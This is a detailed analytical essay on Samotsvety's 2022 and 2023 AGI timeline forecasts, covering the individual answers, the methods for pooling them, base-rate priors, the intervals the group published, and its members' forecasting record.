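Six of the eight had a median year between 2034 and 2039, but F8 and F9 gave much later years, which raised the average to 2041. The forecasters' 10% dates all fell between 2025 and 2028. Their 90% dates ranged from 2075 to 2250, and none was within 35 years of the average 90% date.

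F1 had the earliest median year and F9 the latest, 26 years apart, but F9's 10% date is two years earlier than F1's. F1 gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 39% chance by 2030, an increase of 29 percentage points in two years. F1 may have had a particular reason to expect AGI around then, or the two answers may not be very consistent. F9 spread the probability far more evenly over the century.

They also disagreed about how likely AGI would be to arrive by 2100 if it had not arrived by 2050. F1 gave a 25% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2050 and a 3% chance that it would arrive between 2050 and 2100, which implies a 12% chance of arrival by 2100 in that case. F9's figures imply 41%. F1 seems to have thought that AGI would come fairly soon or quite possibly never, while F9 thought it could come in almost any decade.

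### Why two forecasters gave no 90% date

A forecaster can name a 90% date only if they think AGI has at least a 90% chance of ever arriving. F1 and F6 both put that chance between 80% and 90%. F1 thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI for good, though this was very uncertain. F6 pointed to existential risks other than misaligned AI, and noted that these risks increase as people use more advanced AI systems, for example in nuclear command and control.

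The average 90% date of 2164 leaves out F1 and F6, so it covers only the six forecasters who were surest that AGI would eventually arrive. If we count F1 and F6 as "never", the median of the eight answers falls between 2200 and 2250.

### What Taiwan has to do with it

Samotsvety said in a footnote that its 31% forecast for AGI by 2030 depended significantly on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. Factories there make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, which AI developers need in huge numbers. The group estimated that AGI by 2030 would be "roughly 20% more likely" without such a conflict, but considered this highly uncertain.

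"20% more likely" could mean a fifth more, which would raise the 31% to 37%, or 20 percentage points more, which would raise it to 51%. We can check which reading makes sense because the 31% has to be an average of the forecasts with and without a conflict, weighted by the chance of each. If a conflict would make AGI by 2030 impossible, the chance of a conflict would have to be about 17% under the first reading and 39% under the second. It would have to be higher if AGI were still possible during a conflict.

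When Dylan Matthews sat in on the group's call, members gave between 8% and 24% for China controlling at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. A blockade or a failed invasion is more likely than that, but a 39% chance of conflict would still be much higher than those estimates, so the group probably meant that its forecast for AGI by 2030 was 37% without a conflict. If the chance of a conflict was 25%, for example, the forecast with one would be about 13%.

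China had neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan by the start of December 2026. Taiwan held nationwide local elections on 28 November (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, 2026). But the threat remains. In August, the Taiwanese government said in its annual review that China was strengthening its control of the air and sea around the island (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby*, 2026).

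### The chance of AGI in each year

The 63% chance of AGI by 2050 covers the whole period, so to see which years the forecasters thought most likely, we can calculate the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already.

The average forecast leaves a 90% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2026 and a 69% chance that it has not arrived by 2030. Dividing 69 by 90 gives 0.767, the chance of getting through those four years without AGI. If every year is equally risky, the chance of getting through one of them is the fourth root of 0.767, or 0.936. The chance of AGI arriving in any one year is therefore about 6.4%. The same method works for the later periods:

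| Period | No AGI by the start | No AGI by the end | Chance of AGI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 90% | 69% | 6.4% |
| 2030 to 2041 | 69% | 50% | 2.9% |
| 2041 to 2050 | 50% | 37% | 3.3% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 37% | 19% | 1.3% |

Before 2026, the chance of AGI arriving was roughly 3% a year. The forecasters therefore thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year of the late 2020s as in the years just before or after.

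These figures are approximate because Samotsvety asked for dates and probabilities separately and averaged each column separately. The average of several median years is not generally the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. For example, the median years of F1 and F9 average 2047, but if we draw a smooth curve through each person's answers, the average of the two curves passes 50% in about 2042. The small rise from 2.9% to 3.3% in the 2040s could easily come from this mismatch. The 6.4% is also sensitive to rounding and to small changes in the dates. If the average 10% date had been 2025 instead of 2026, the figure would have been 5.2%.

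The yearly chance also falls after 2030 for seven of the eight forecasters individually, so the peak in the late 2020s is not just a product of averaging. The exception is F4, whose yearly chance rises slightly, from 3.8% to 4.3%.

The long decline after 2030 may reflect the forecasters' uncertainty about how hard AGI would be to build, rather than an expectation that progress would slow down. If AGI had not arrived by 2050, they would have learned that it was harder than many people thought, and another year of work would then seem less likely to be enough. Disagreement within the group has a similar effect on the average. F8 and F9, who had the latest median years, are a quarter of the group but account for about 35% of the probability left after 2050.

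EdoArad, a commenter under Samotsvety's post, found a formula that describes the whole curve fairly well:

probability = ½ × log₁₀(year − 2022) − 0.15

Each doubling of the time since 2022 adds about 15 percentage points to the probability. The formula gives 30% after 8 years (2030), 45% after 16 years (2038) and 60% after 32 years (2054). It can't hold forever, because the probability would pass 100% after about 200 years.

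### How far the group had moved

The 2023 forecasters did not give a probability for 2042, but their average reached 50% in 2041 and was rising by between one and two percentage points a year. That makes it about 52% by late 2042, when the 20 years in the 2022 question end. With this estimate, we can compare the two rounds:

| | September 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by late 2042 | 32% | About 52% |
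| AGI between then and 2100 | 41% | About 29% |
| AGI after 2100 or never | 27% | 19% |

In September, Samotsvety thought AGI was about half as likely to arrive within 20 years as not. By January, four and a half months later, its 20-year forecast had risen by about 20 percentage points, making arrival slightly more likely than not. Its forecast for arrival by 2100 rose from 73% to 81%. The group described the older figures as "a bit lower", which is fair for the 2100 forecast but not for the 20-year one. Epoch AI called the new timelines "significantly shorter". *Future Matters #7*, a newsletter issue by van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, also summarised the update as a shortening of timelines. Stafforini took part in both forecasting rounds.

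The group's forecasts for the years after 2042 hardly changed. The 2022 forecasts implied about a 60% chance of AGI arriving by 2100 if it had not arrived by late 2042, and the 2023 forecasts implied about the same chance (29 out of 48). The 2100 forecast rose only because the forecasters thought AGI was more likely to arrive in the first 20 years, so we need to explain why they became more confident about that period.

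### Why the group gave less weight to base rates

Samotsvety gave several reasons for the change. The most specific was that the group as a whole had come to rely more on direct questions, such as how AI would progress year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether there would be a war over Taiwan. Some forecasters still gave substantial weight to "more skeptical probabilities" from Laplace's law and semi-informative priors.

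Laplace's law estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. We add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the fraction of successes. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the law to AGI by treating each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a failed attempt. By the end of 2022 there had been 67 failures. Adding the imaginary observations gives one success in 69, so the estimated chance of AGI in 2023 was about 1.4%.

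Each further year of failure makes success in the next year slightly less likely. After N failed years, the chance of at least one success in the next k years works out as:

k / (N + 1 + k)

For the eight years from 2023 to 2030, this is 8/76, or 11%. The law requires no knowledge of AI, so it is hard to bias, but it also leaves out almost everything we know.

In 1956, before any failures, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson thought this was far too high, and developed semi-informative priors to fix it. The method sets the first-year chance by looking at comparable projects, such as other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Starting at 1 in 300 and counting 67 failures gives about a 2% chance of AGI by 2030.

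Davidson also tried counting attempts by research or computation instead of by calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain more attempts than the past ones, which raised the probabilities. A weighted average of the versions put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The priors are "semi-informative" because they are based on research effort and similar technologies but not on how good AI already is.

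The next table compares these methods with the group's forecast. It also includes Cotra's "bio anchors" model of when transformative AI (TAI) will become affordable. The figures for semi-informative priors and bio anchors come from Epoch AI's review. Definitions of AGI and TAI vary by row.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's law, from the start of 2023 | 11% | 29% | 53% |
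| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Bio anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |

A forecaster who relied less on Laplace's law could have raised their forecast a lot without learning anything new about AI. For example, if their own study of AI suggested a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, giving that equal weight with the 11% from Laplace's law would produce a forecast of about 25%. Reducing the law's weight to a quarter would raise the forecast to about 33%.

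At least one member, Sempere, had defended Laplace's law, in the comments under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), a forum post introducing the research. Sempere argued that the law's 50% chance of AGI in the first year might not have looked so absurd in 1956, because the organisers of that year's Dartmouth workshop expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer. Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice, because we know that AGI is unusually ambitious largely from researchers' long failure to reach it, and the law already takes that failure into account.

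Davidson replied that AGI would have seemed highly ambitious even in 1956, since it would automate almost all labour, but admitted that knowing about the later failures might have influenced the choice of starting probability. Davidson's strongest argument was that Laplace's law has already failed badly, because it implied that AGI would almost certainly arrive within a few decades of 1956. Someone who initially gave some weight to the law and some to a more cautious rule should therefore have almost abandoned the law by now.

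That argument supports the group's decision to rely less on Laplace's law, but it doesn't support higher forecasts, because the more cautious rules that remain give even lower probabilities. The group needed some other reason to think that 31% by 2030 was more realistic than 6% or 11%.

Epoch AI attributed much of the change to a shift from the outside view to the inside view. An outside-view forecast is based on how often similar things have happened, and an inside-view forecast on the details of the case. Bio anchors is an inside-view model, and its 78% by 2100 is close to the group's 81%, but its 8% by 2030 is about a quarter of the group's figure. The group's high forecast for 2030 must therefore have come mostly from the members' own judgement of where AI was heading.

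Little of that judgement is on record. When a commenter asked whether the group was also making short-term forecasts about AI, Yagudin mentioned having privately written down some "soft expectations" for the next generation of language models, but not yet any detailed expectations for each year. The group may have discussed year-by-year forecasts at length, but it did not publish one.

### The other reasons: more thought, new systems and new money

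Samotsvety also said that its members had had more time to think, including about how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they came across. This is an odd reason for a higher forecast, because correcting for a surplus of arguments for early AGI should lower estimates. Samotsvety did not explain this. Perhaps the members had corrected too much in September, or perhaps this consideration did lower their forecasts but other reasons outweighed it.

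The members had also used the latest AI systems extensively and had seen other people build exciting applications with them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the two rounds. Using a system helps forecasters judge what it can do, but is weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. ChatGPT was based on a GPT-3.5 model, and much of what surprised the public was already possible with earlier models. Forecasters who knew those models well had less reason to change their minds than people new to the technology.

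Samotsvety's last piece of evidence was that Microsoft had been in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. OpenAI (2023) confirmed a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" on 23 January, two days after the group met. Van der Merwe and Stafforini put it at $10 billion. More money pays for more computation and more researchers, so the news was a good reason to expect faster progress. But Microsoft had already invested in 2019 and 2021, and anyone who expected spending on AI to keep growing would have allowed for some of this investment in September.

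Other financial evidence pointed the opposite way. In the same issue of the newsletter, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised *AGI and the EMH*, an essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish about the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices reflect all available information. *AGI and the EMH* argues that real interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer, or to die, have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay more to attract their money. Rates were not high, so either transformative AI was further off than many people in the EA movement believed, or investors were badly underestimating it. Interest rates were broader evidence than Microsoft's investment, because they reflected the choices of investors all over the world rather than those of one company with a special interest in AI.

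### What else changed between the rounds

The definition of AGI, the method of combining the answers and some of the participants had changed between the two sets of figures. Any of these changes could have moved the result without anyone changing their mind about AI, but Samotsvety compared the figures as though they answered much the same question.

The change in definition could have contributed most to the rise. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament thought AI was far more likely to pass a set of tests, including an adversarial Turing test, than to meet a definition like Samotsvety's from 2022. If Samotsvety's members saw even a fraction of that difference between their 2022 and 2023 definitions, the change could account for the whole 20-point rise. But they had instructions to read the 2023 definition "in spirit", and some may have had economic transformation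 in mind both times.

An invented example helps show the effect of the other two changes. Suppose the eleven forecasters in 2022 gave AGI these chances of arriving within 20 years: 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 70%. These numbers fit the published range, and Lifland's method of dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of odds gives the published 32%. A plain average of all eleven, the method used for the 2023 headline figures, gives 34%. So the new method alone probably made little difference.

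Changes in who took part could have moved the average more. If the three lowest forecasters in the example dropped out and the other eight repeated their answers, the average would rise to 41%. If the three highest dropped out instead, it would fall to 26%. Nobody outside the group knows whether the three people who actually dropped out were among the sceptics, though Samotsvety described the two sets of forecasters as "very similar".

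The format also changed, from a survey Lifland sent out in 2022 to a meeting in 2023 where members discussed their predictions. Discussion tends to bring people's answers closer together, and the range did shrink. Answers to the 20-year question ran from 10% to 70% in 2022, and from a little under 40% to about 65% in 2023, if we interpolate between the individual 2023 answers.

However, changes in who took part and how their forecasts were pooled can't explain all of the movement. In 2022, no forecaster gave AGI more than an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. In 2023, three did: F3 said 87%, F5 said 91% and F4 said 93%. Only two of the 2023 forecasters were new, so at least one of these three forecasts came from somebody who had said 80% or less four months earlier. That person either changed their mind about AI or answered differently because the definition had changed.

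To separate the causes of the change, we would need each returning member's forecasts from both years. Lifland published only the pooled results and the ranges from 2022, and the 2023 forecasts are anonymous, so nobody outside the group can match them. Even matched forecasts would not show how much of the change came from the definition, unless some members had also forecast AGI under both definitions at the same time.

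## How were the forecasts combined, and does the method matter?

Samotsvety pooled its members' forecasts differently in the two rounds, but the method hardly affects the estimated chance of AGI by a given year. Four common ways of pooling the 2023 answers give results within three percentage points of each other. The year by which AGI reaches a 50% chance varies more, from 2038 to 2043 depending on the calculation.

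### The two procedures

In 2022, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest of the eleven answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. In 2023, Samotsvety kept all eight answers, used their arithmetic mean for the headline figures, and showed the geometric mean of odds in a separate row.

Odds are another way to write a probability. A probability p becomes p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25, because the event is a quarter as likely to happen as not. To find the geometric mean of n numbers, multiply them together and take the nth root. The full rule is:

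pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Many writers call this rule "averaging log odds", because averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

These are the eight answers from 2023 on AGI by 2030, from lowest to highest:

| Probability | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
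| Odds | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.351 | 0.389 | 0.493 | 0.538 | 0.639 | 0.667 |

The eight odds multiply to about 0.00115, and the eighth root of that is 0.429. Dividing 0.429 by 1.429 gives a pooled probability of 30.0%. The plain average is 30.5%.

Lifland's 2022 method would drop the 20% and 40% forecasts. The odds for the other six multiply to 0.00692, and the sixth root is 0.437, which converts to a probability of 30.4%. This is slightly higher than the result with all eight forecasts because, measured by the ratio of odds, 20% was further below the rest of the group than 40% was above it.

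The same calculations for all three years, with the median (the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers) for comparison, give:

| Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (2023 headline) | 30.5% | 62.5% | 80.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% |
| The same, after trimming (2022 method) | 30.4% | 63.8% | 82.0% |
| Median | 30.5% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

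If the group had kept its 2022 method, it would have published 30%, 64% and 82% instead of 31%, 63% and 81%. Its forecast for 2100 would have risen nine points since September instead of eight.

Samotsvety's table also has a row for the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, which is not quite a proper pooling rule. For 2030, it gives a 29.7% chance that AGI arrives and a 69.2% chance that it does not, which add up to only about 99%. Scaling the two figures up to total 100% turns the rule into the geometric mean of odds and raises the 29.7% to 30.0%. In *Aggregating forecasts*, an early forum post on pooling, Jaime Sevilla credits another user with pointing out this fix.

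### When the choice of rule matters

The rules give similar results here because all the 2023 probabilities lie between 20% and 93%. The results can differ widely when a forecaster is nearly certain. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. The plain average is 25.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1/99 and 1, is about 0.1, which gives a pooled probability of about 9%.

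The results differ because the two rules measure distance differently. The odds at 9% are about a tenth of the odds at 50% and about ten times the odds at 1%, so 9% is the midpoint when distance is measured by ratios of odds. If the sceptic moves from 1% to 0.01%, the plain average barely changes, falling to 25.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%.

In the 2022 round, answers ranged from 4% to 98% for an existential catastrophe and went as high as 99.5% for transformative AI. Lifland's choice of rule for combining them could therefore have affected those results more than the AGI forecasts, where answers ranged from 10% to 80%. Nobody outside the group can check this without the individual answers.

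### The case for pooling odds

Sevilla, who later co-wrote Epoch AI's review of AI timelines, was the EA movement's best-known advocate of the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla (2021) recommended it as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, partly because it had outperformed the plain average and the median in the two large tests Sevilla knew of.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports a forecasting study with more than 1,300 participants and 69 geopolitical events, in which its formula for combining forecasts did better than several widely used rules. The formula averaged the log odds, but it also had an adjustable setting that could push the result towards 0% or 100%, so its success is only partly evidence for the simpler rule that Lifland used.

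The other was an analysis by a forum user, Simon M, of about 850 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known. The geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the plain average. A 1978 experiment found the two kinds of mean about equally accurate. Sevilla suspected this was because few of its forecasts were extreme enough for the two methods to give different results.

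Sevilla argued on theoretical grounds that only this kind of rule makes a group respond to evidence as a single rational person would. Suppose two forecasters give an event 20% and 50%, then see news that both think is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four, which moves them to 50% and 80%. Pooling their odds gives 33% before the news and 67% after it. Multiplying the earlier pooled odds by four also gives 67%.

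The plain average lacks this property, so the group's answer would depend on whether members pooled their forecasts before or after updating on the news. The average is 35% before the news and 65% after each member updates, but updating the 35% directly gives 68%.

Pooling odds also reduces the effect of a forecaster who says 50% only for lack of a better idea. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives an example with an AI system that forecasts each question several times. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the plain average drops to 86%, but the geometric mean of odds drops only to 91%. However, pooling odds did not consistently do better in the paper's tests.

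### The case for plain averages

Alex Mennen (2021) defended the plain average in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Mennen's first objection to pooling the odds was that the resulting probabilities of several alternatives may not add up to 100%. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry each event should get a third, but pooling the odds gives each about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%.

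Samotsvety's own answers have the same problem. Each member's probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a probability for each of four periods, and those can be pooled too:

| AGI arrives | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Between 2030 and 2050 | 32.0% | 31.6% |
| Between 2050 and 2100 | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| After 2100 or never | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| Total | 100% | About 95% |

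When the odds rule is applied to each period separately, the pooled probabilities add up to almost 5 percentage points less than 100%. Much of the gap comes from F1, who gave AGI only a 3% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, which pulled the pooled figure for that period down to 16.0%. Subtracting the pooled forecast for 2050 from the one for 2100 gives 19.5% instead.

One commenter suggested scaling the results up to total 100%. Mennen answered that the probability of an event would then depend on which other questions the experts were asked.

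Mennen's second objection was that one unreliable person can move a geometric mean of odds without limit. Suppose ten of eleven forecasters say 80% and the last says 99.5%. The plain average is 82% and the geometric mean of odds is 85%. If the last forecaster says 99.9999% instead, the plain average stays at 82%, but the geometric mean of odds rises to 93%. If they say 100%, their odds are infinite and the pooled forecast is 100%, whatever the other ten say.

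Mennen also argued that probabilities are the right scale for making decisions. If a government doesn't know whether to trust the forecaster who said 1% or the one who said 50%, there may be an even chance that the one who said 50% is right. It would be rash to prepare as though the risk were only 9%, and even more rash to cut that to 1% because the sceptic had become more certain.

One commenter gave a counterexample in which nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The plain average is 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. But another commenter described a case with similar numbers in which the outlier is right, so it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether an outlier is wrong. In that case, nine people guess from general knowledge that a given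 genetic sequence is very unlikely to infect them within a year, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

### What trimming fixes

Lifland's trimming removes a single extreme answer. In the example with ten forecasters at 80%, dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves nine at 80%, so the result is 80% whether the eleventh forecaster said 99.5% or 100%.

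Trimming one forecast from each end doesn't protect against a second extreme forecast on the same side. If two of the eleven forecasts are 99.9999%, one remains after trimming and raises the pooled forecast to 94%. This may have mattered in 2022, because Lifland mentioned one or two outliers at each end on a few of the questions.

Trimming can also remove the best-informed person in the group. Sevilla advised excluding only outliers who are poorly calibrated, or using the median if that is impossible. Lifland dropped the extreme answers automatically, without judging whether the people who gave them were wrong. An automatic rule does prevent the person pooling the forecasts from choosing whom to exclude after seeing the answers. Sevilla warned against picking a method because one likes its result.

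Another option is to move extreme answers to a fixed limit instead of dropping them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried this on a large survey of AI researchers because many forecasts were so close to 0% or 100% that the geometric mean of odds was unusable. The choice of limit changed the results so much that Adamczewski considered the method unsuitable for headline figures. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean was about the same as a plain average, so using a plain average amounted to treating anyone who was more than 90% sure as only 90% sure.

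### Which rule suits this group?

The dispute has no general winner because the right rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions under which each of several rules gives exactly the right probability:

- The plain average is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and each case is equally likely to be the real one. In their example, a question mentions "Cambridge" without saying whether it means the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the answer is 30% for one and 80% for the other, the overall probability is 55%.
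- The geometric mean of odds is right when the forecasters are repeating the same evidence, or when two forecasters with separate evidence are both overconfident in a particular way, reporting log odds twice as large as they should.
- Neither is right when well-calibrated forecasters have separate evidence. If two people start at 50% and each independently finds reasons to say 80%, the combined evidence justifies 94%. Both kinds of mean give 80%.

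Samotsvety's members fit all three descriptions to some extent. They had read the same report and discussed the subject together, which is a reason to pool odds. They may also have understood AGI differently from one another, as in the question about Cambridge, because their instructions were to read the definition "in spirit". Each also knew some things that the others didn't.

Another commenter under Mennen's post simulated experts who all follow the same stream of news but stop reading at different times. Those who read longest know the most and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so the geometric mean of odds, which gives extremes more influence, beat the plain average. The simulation fits a group with shared sources better than one whose members define a term differently.

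Forecasters are usually said to need "extremizing", or pushing their pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%, when they have separate evidence. Baron, Mellers and colleagues argued in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too moderate. Sevilla also tentatively recommended extremizing in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021). The simplest method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one.

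Extremizing would have changed Samotsvety's results far more than switching between the two kinds of mean. Raising the odds to a power of 1.5, chosen only for illustration, would make the forecasts based on odds 22% by 2030, 69% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The chance of AGI between 2030 and 2050 would rise from 33% to 47%. The year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50% would stay the same, because 50% corresponds to odds of 1, which stay at 1 when raised to any power.

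There is little reason to think that pushing the combined forecasts further from 50% would have improved them. Members who share most of their evidence have less reason to become more confident when they agree. In Simon M's data, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 did not improve the unweighted forecasts, possibly because forecasters on Metaculus had become less underconfident over time.

Choosing how much weight to give each forecast may help more than changing the formula for combining them. When Simon M gave recent forecasts more weight, the plain average's Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to odds. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment with AI forecasters, reported in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They tested whether each of 1,121 pairs of language models could match a stronger model. With equal weights,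 6% of the pairs succeeded using the plain average and 5% using the geometric mean of odds. When the researchers chose the weights using past questions, 28% succeeded with a weighted sum of probabilities.

Samotsvety gave every member equal weight in both rounds, except those Lifland dropped. It could not have learned weights as Peng and colleagues did, because no question about the arrival of AGI had been settled. It could have weighted members by their records on other subjects, but only by assuming that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AGI.

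### When does AGI become as likely as not?

For the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, the answers from 2023 support several figures:

| Calculation | 50% date |
|---|---|
| Median of the members' dates | 2038 |
| Plain average of the members' dates (published) | 2041 |
| EdoArad's logarithmic curve | 2042 |
| Atkinson's gamma curves | 2043 |

The median is earliest because the late dates from F8 and F9 raise the average but not the median. Four members gave dates up to 2037 and four gave dates from 2039 onwards, so 2038 is the point at which half of the group thought AGI was more likely than not to have arrived. If F9 had said 2160 instead of 2060, the median would have stayed at 2038 and the average would have moved to 2054.

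Adamczewski points out that the median has another advantage, which is that taking the median of the forecasters' dates gives the same curve as taking the median of their probabilities. Averages don't have this property. For example, the forecasters' dates average 2041, but a straight line between their average probabilities for 2030 and 2050 reaches 50% in 2042.

EdoArad, the commenter who fitted a logarithmic curve to the group's answers, also got 2042. The curve reaches 10% in 2025 and 90% in 2148. EdoArad suggested that people are about as likely to guess twice the true wait for AGI as half of it, which would justify taking the geometric mean of the waiting times.

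Samotsvety's table includes a geometric mean of the dates, calculated from calendar years. Since 2034 and 2060 differ by only about 1% as numbers, the result is within a week of the ordinary average. Counting the years from the start of 2023 instead gives a geometric mean wait of about 17 years, which puts the date at 2040.

David Atkinson of Epoch AI took a more elaborate approach. Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution to each member's answers. This is a family of smooth curves, often used for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers that set its shape and scale. Each fitted curve gives a probability of AGI for every year, and Atkinson pooled the eight curves year by year with the geometric mean of odds. The results were:

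| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Atkinson's curves | 28% | 59% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

The probabilities differ most for 2100, and the shape of the curves probably explains much of the difference. A gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the belief that AGI may never arrive. F1 gave 75% by 2050 but only 78% by 2100. The simplest gamma curve, with the same chance of AGI every year, would reach 98% by 2100 if it passed through F1's answer for 2050. A better fit would compromise between the two answers, but no gamma curve can rise quickly to 75% and then almost stop.

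A gamma curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through all six of a member's answers except by luck. Adamczewski found some severe misfits in the survey of AI researchers, where each respondent gave only three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Changing the type of curve made little difference to the survey's overall results, because most of the fits were acceptable. Samotsvety had only eight forecasters, so one or two bad fits could have affected the combined forecast more.

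Atkinson's 89% therefore summarizes the members' forecasts for 2100 less faithfully than the published 81% does. The 2043 date is more credible because it is close to the figures from simpler methods.

The 50% date varies more than the probabilities do because the group's forecast probability rises slowly from year to year. Between 2030 and 2050 it rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year, so a three-point change in the pooled probability moves the date by about two years. Late in the century it rises even more slowly, and the 90% date ranges from 2104 to 2164.

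The form of the question can affect a forecast more than the method of combining the answers. In the survey that Adamczewski studied, some researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 20 years. Others estimated the probability of this happening within 20 years, and their median answer was only 30%. Samotsvety's members each answered both kinds of question, so they could notice such contradictions, and their 50% dates fit their probabilities well.

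### Why 2164 is not the group's 90% date

The published average for the 90% date, 2164, leaves out F1 and F6, who gave none, so it makes the group look more certain than it was.

The table appears to give 2164 as the year when the group's average probability of AGI reaches 90%, but the average was probably still below 90% in that year. Suppose F1 and F6 both believed that the chance of AGI ever arriving was 85%, the middle of the range they gave. The average of all eight forecasts could then reach 90% only when the other six averaged almost 92%. But three of those six don't reach even 90% until 2200, 2250 and 2250.

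### What the published intervals measure

Below the averages, Samotsvety listed 50%, 80% and 95% confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the date by which AGI is 90% likely to have arrived runs from 2008 to 2320. It begins 15 years before the members met, although none of them put that date earlier than 2075.

Samotsvety calculated the 95% interval for each column by taking the average answer and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the members' answers spread around their average. This range would contain about 95% of answers if they followed a symmetrical bell curve, but the answers were lopsided because some dates were centuries away and none could be in the past. For the 90% date, the standard deviation is about 80 years, so the interval extends 156 years either side of 2164 and starts in 2008. Even for the 50% date, the interval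 ends in 2059 and misses F9's answer of 2060.

The intervals show how much the members disagreed, not how uncertain they were about when AGI will arrive. If all eight had given F3's answers, every interval would have shrunk to a single point, even though each member would still have given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2120 or never.

The 80% interval for the 50% date runs from 2030 to 2053. The group's average probabilities imply about a one-in-three chance that AGI will arrive in those years, not the 80% that a reader might infer from the interval.

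## How much weight do these forecasts deserve?

Samotsvety's members had an outstanding record on questions that other people could score, but few of those questions resembled the arrival of AGI. How much weight their AGI forecasts deserve therefore depends on whether their skill carries over to this question and how much they gained from studying AI.

### The competition record

The best-documented results come from INFER, where the three founders competed as a team. They have a relative Brier score for each season, which compares a team's errors with those of other people forecasting the same questions. Negative scores are better than the crowd's. Samotsvety lists these results:

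| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | Not listed |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The 2021 score of −3.259 is 3.7 times the runner-up's, but that doesn't mean the team was 3.7 times as accurate. A Brier score on one question can't exceed 2, even on sites that count both "yes" and "no", so the team's score must be a total over many questions. A team can extend its lead by answering more questions as well as by answering them better. Ratios also mislead when the smaller number is close to zero, as in 2020, when the team's score was 15 times the runner-up's.

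One win could be luck, since some team has to come first, but a second win by a wider margin is much harder to explain that way. By September 2022, members of the group held the top four places on INFER's all-time leaderboard. According to a Vox article that Samotsvety quotes, the gap between them and fifth place was larger than the gap between fifth and tenth.

The INFER team had only three people, so the scores from Good Judgment Open are better evidence about the wider group. Eight of the ten people thanked in the 2023 round have published scores there, and their Brier scores are 24% to 37% lower than the median (lower is better). Samotsvety invited some of them because of such records, so a little of that advantage may be luck that won't last.

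Other entries in the record are much weaker evidence. Samotsvety ranked fourth on Insight Prediction, a small betting site, but says this was the result of "one (1) large bet" on Russia invading Ukraine.

### From twelve months to several decades

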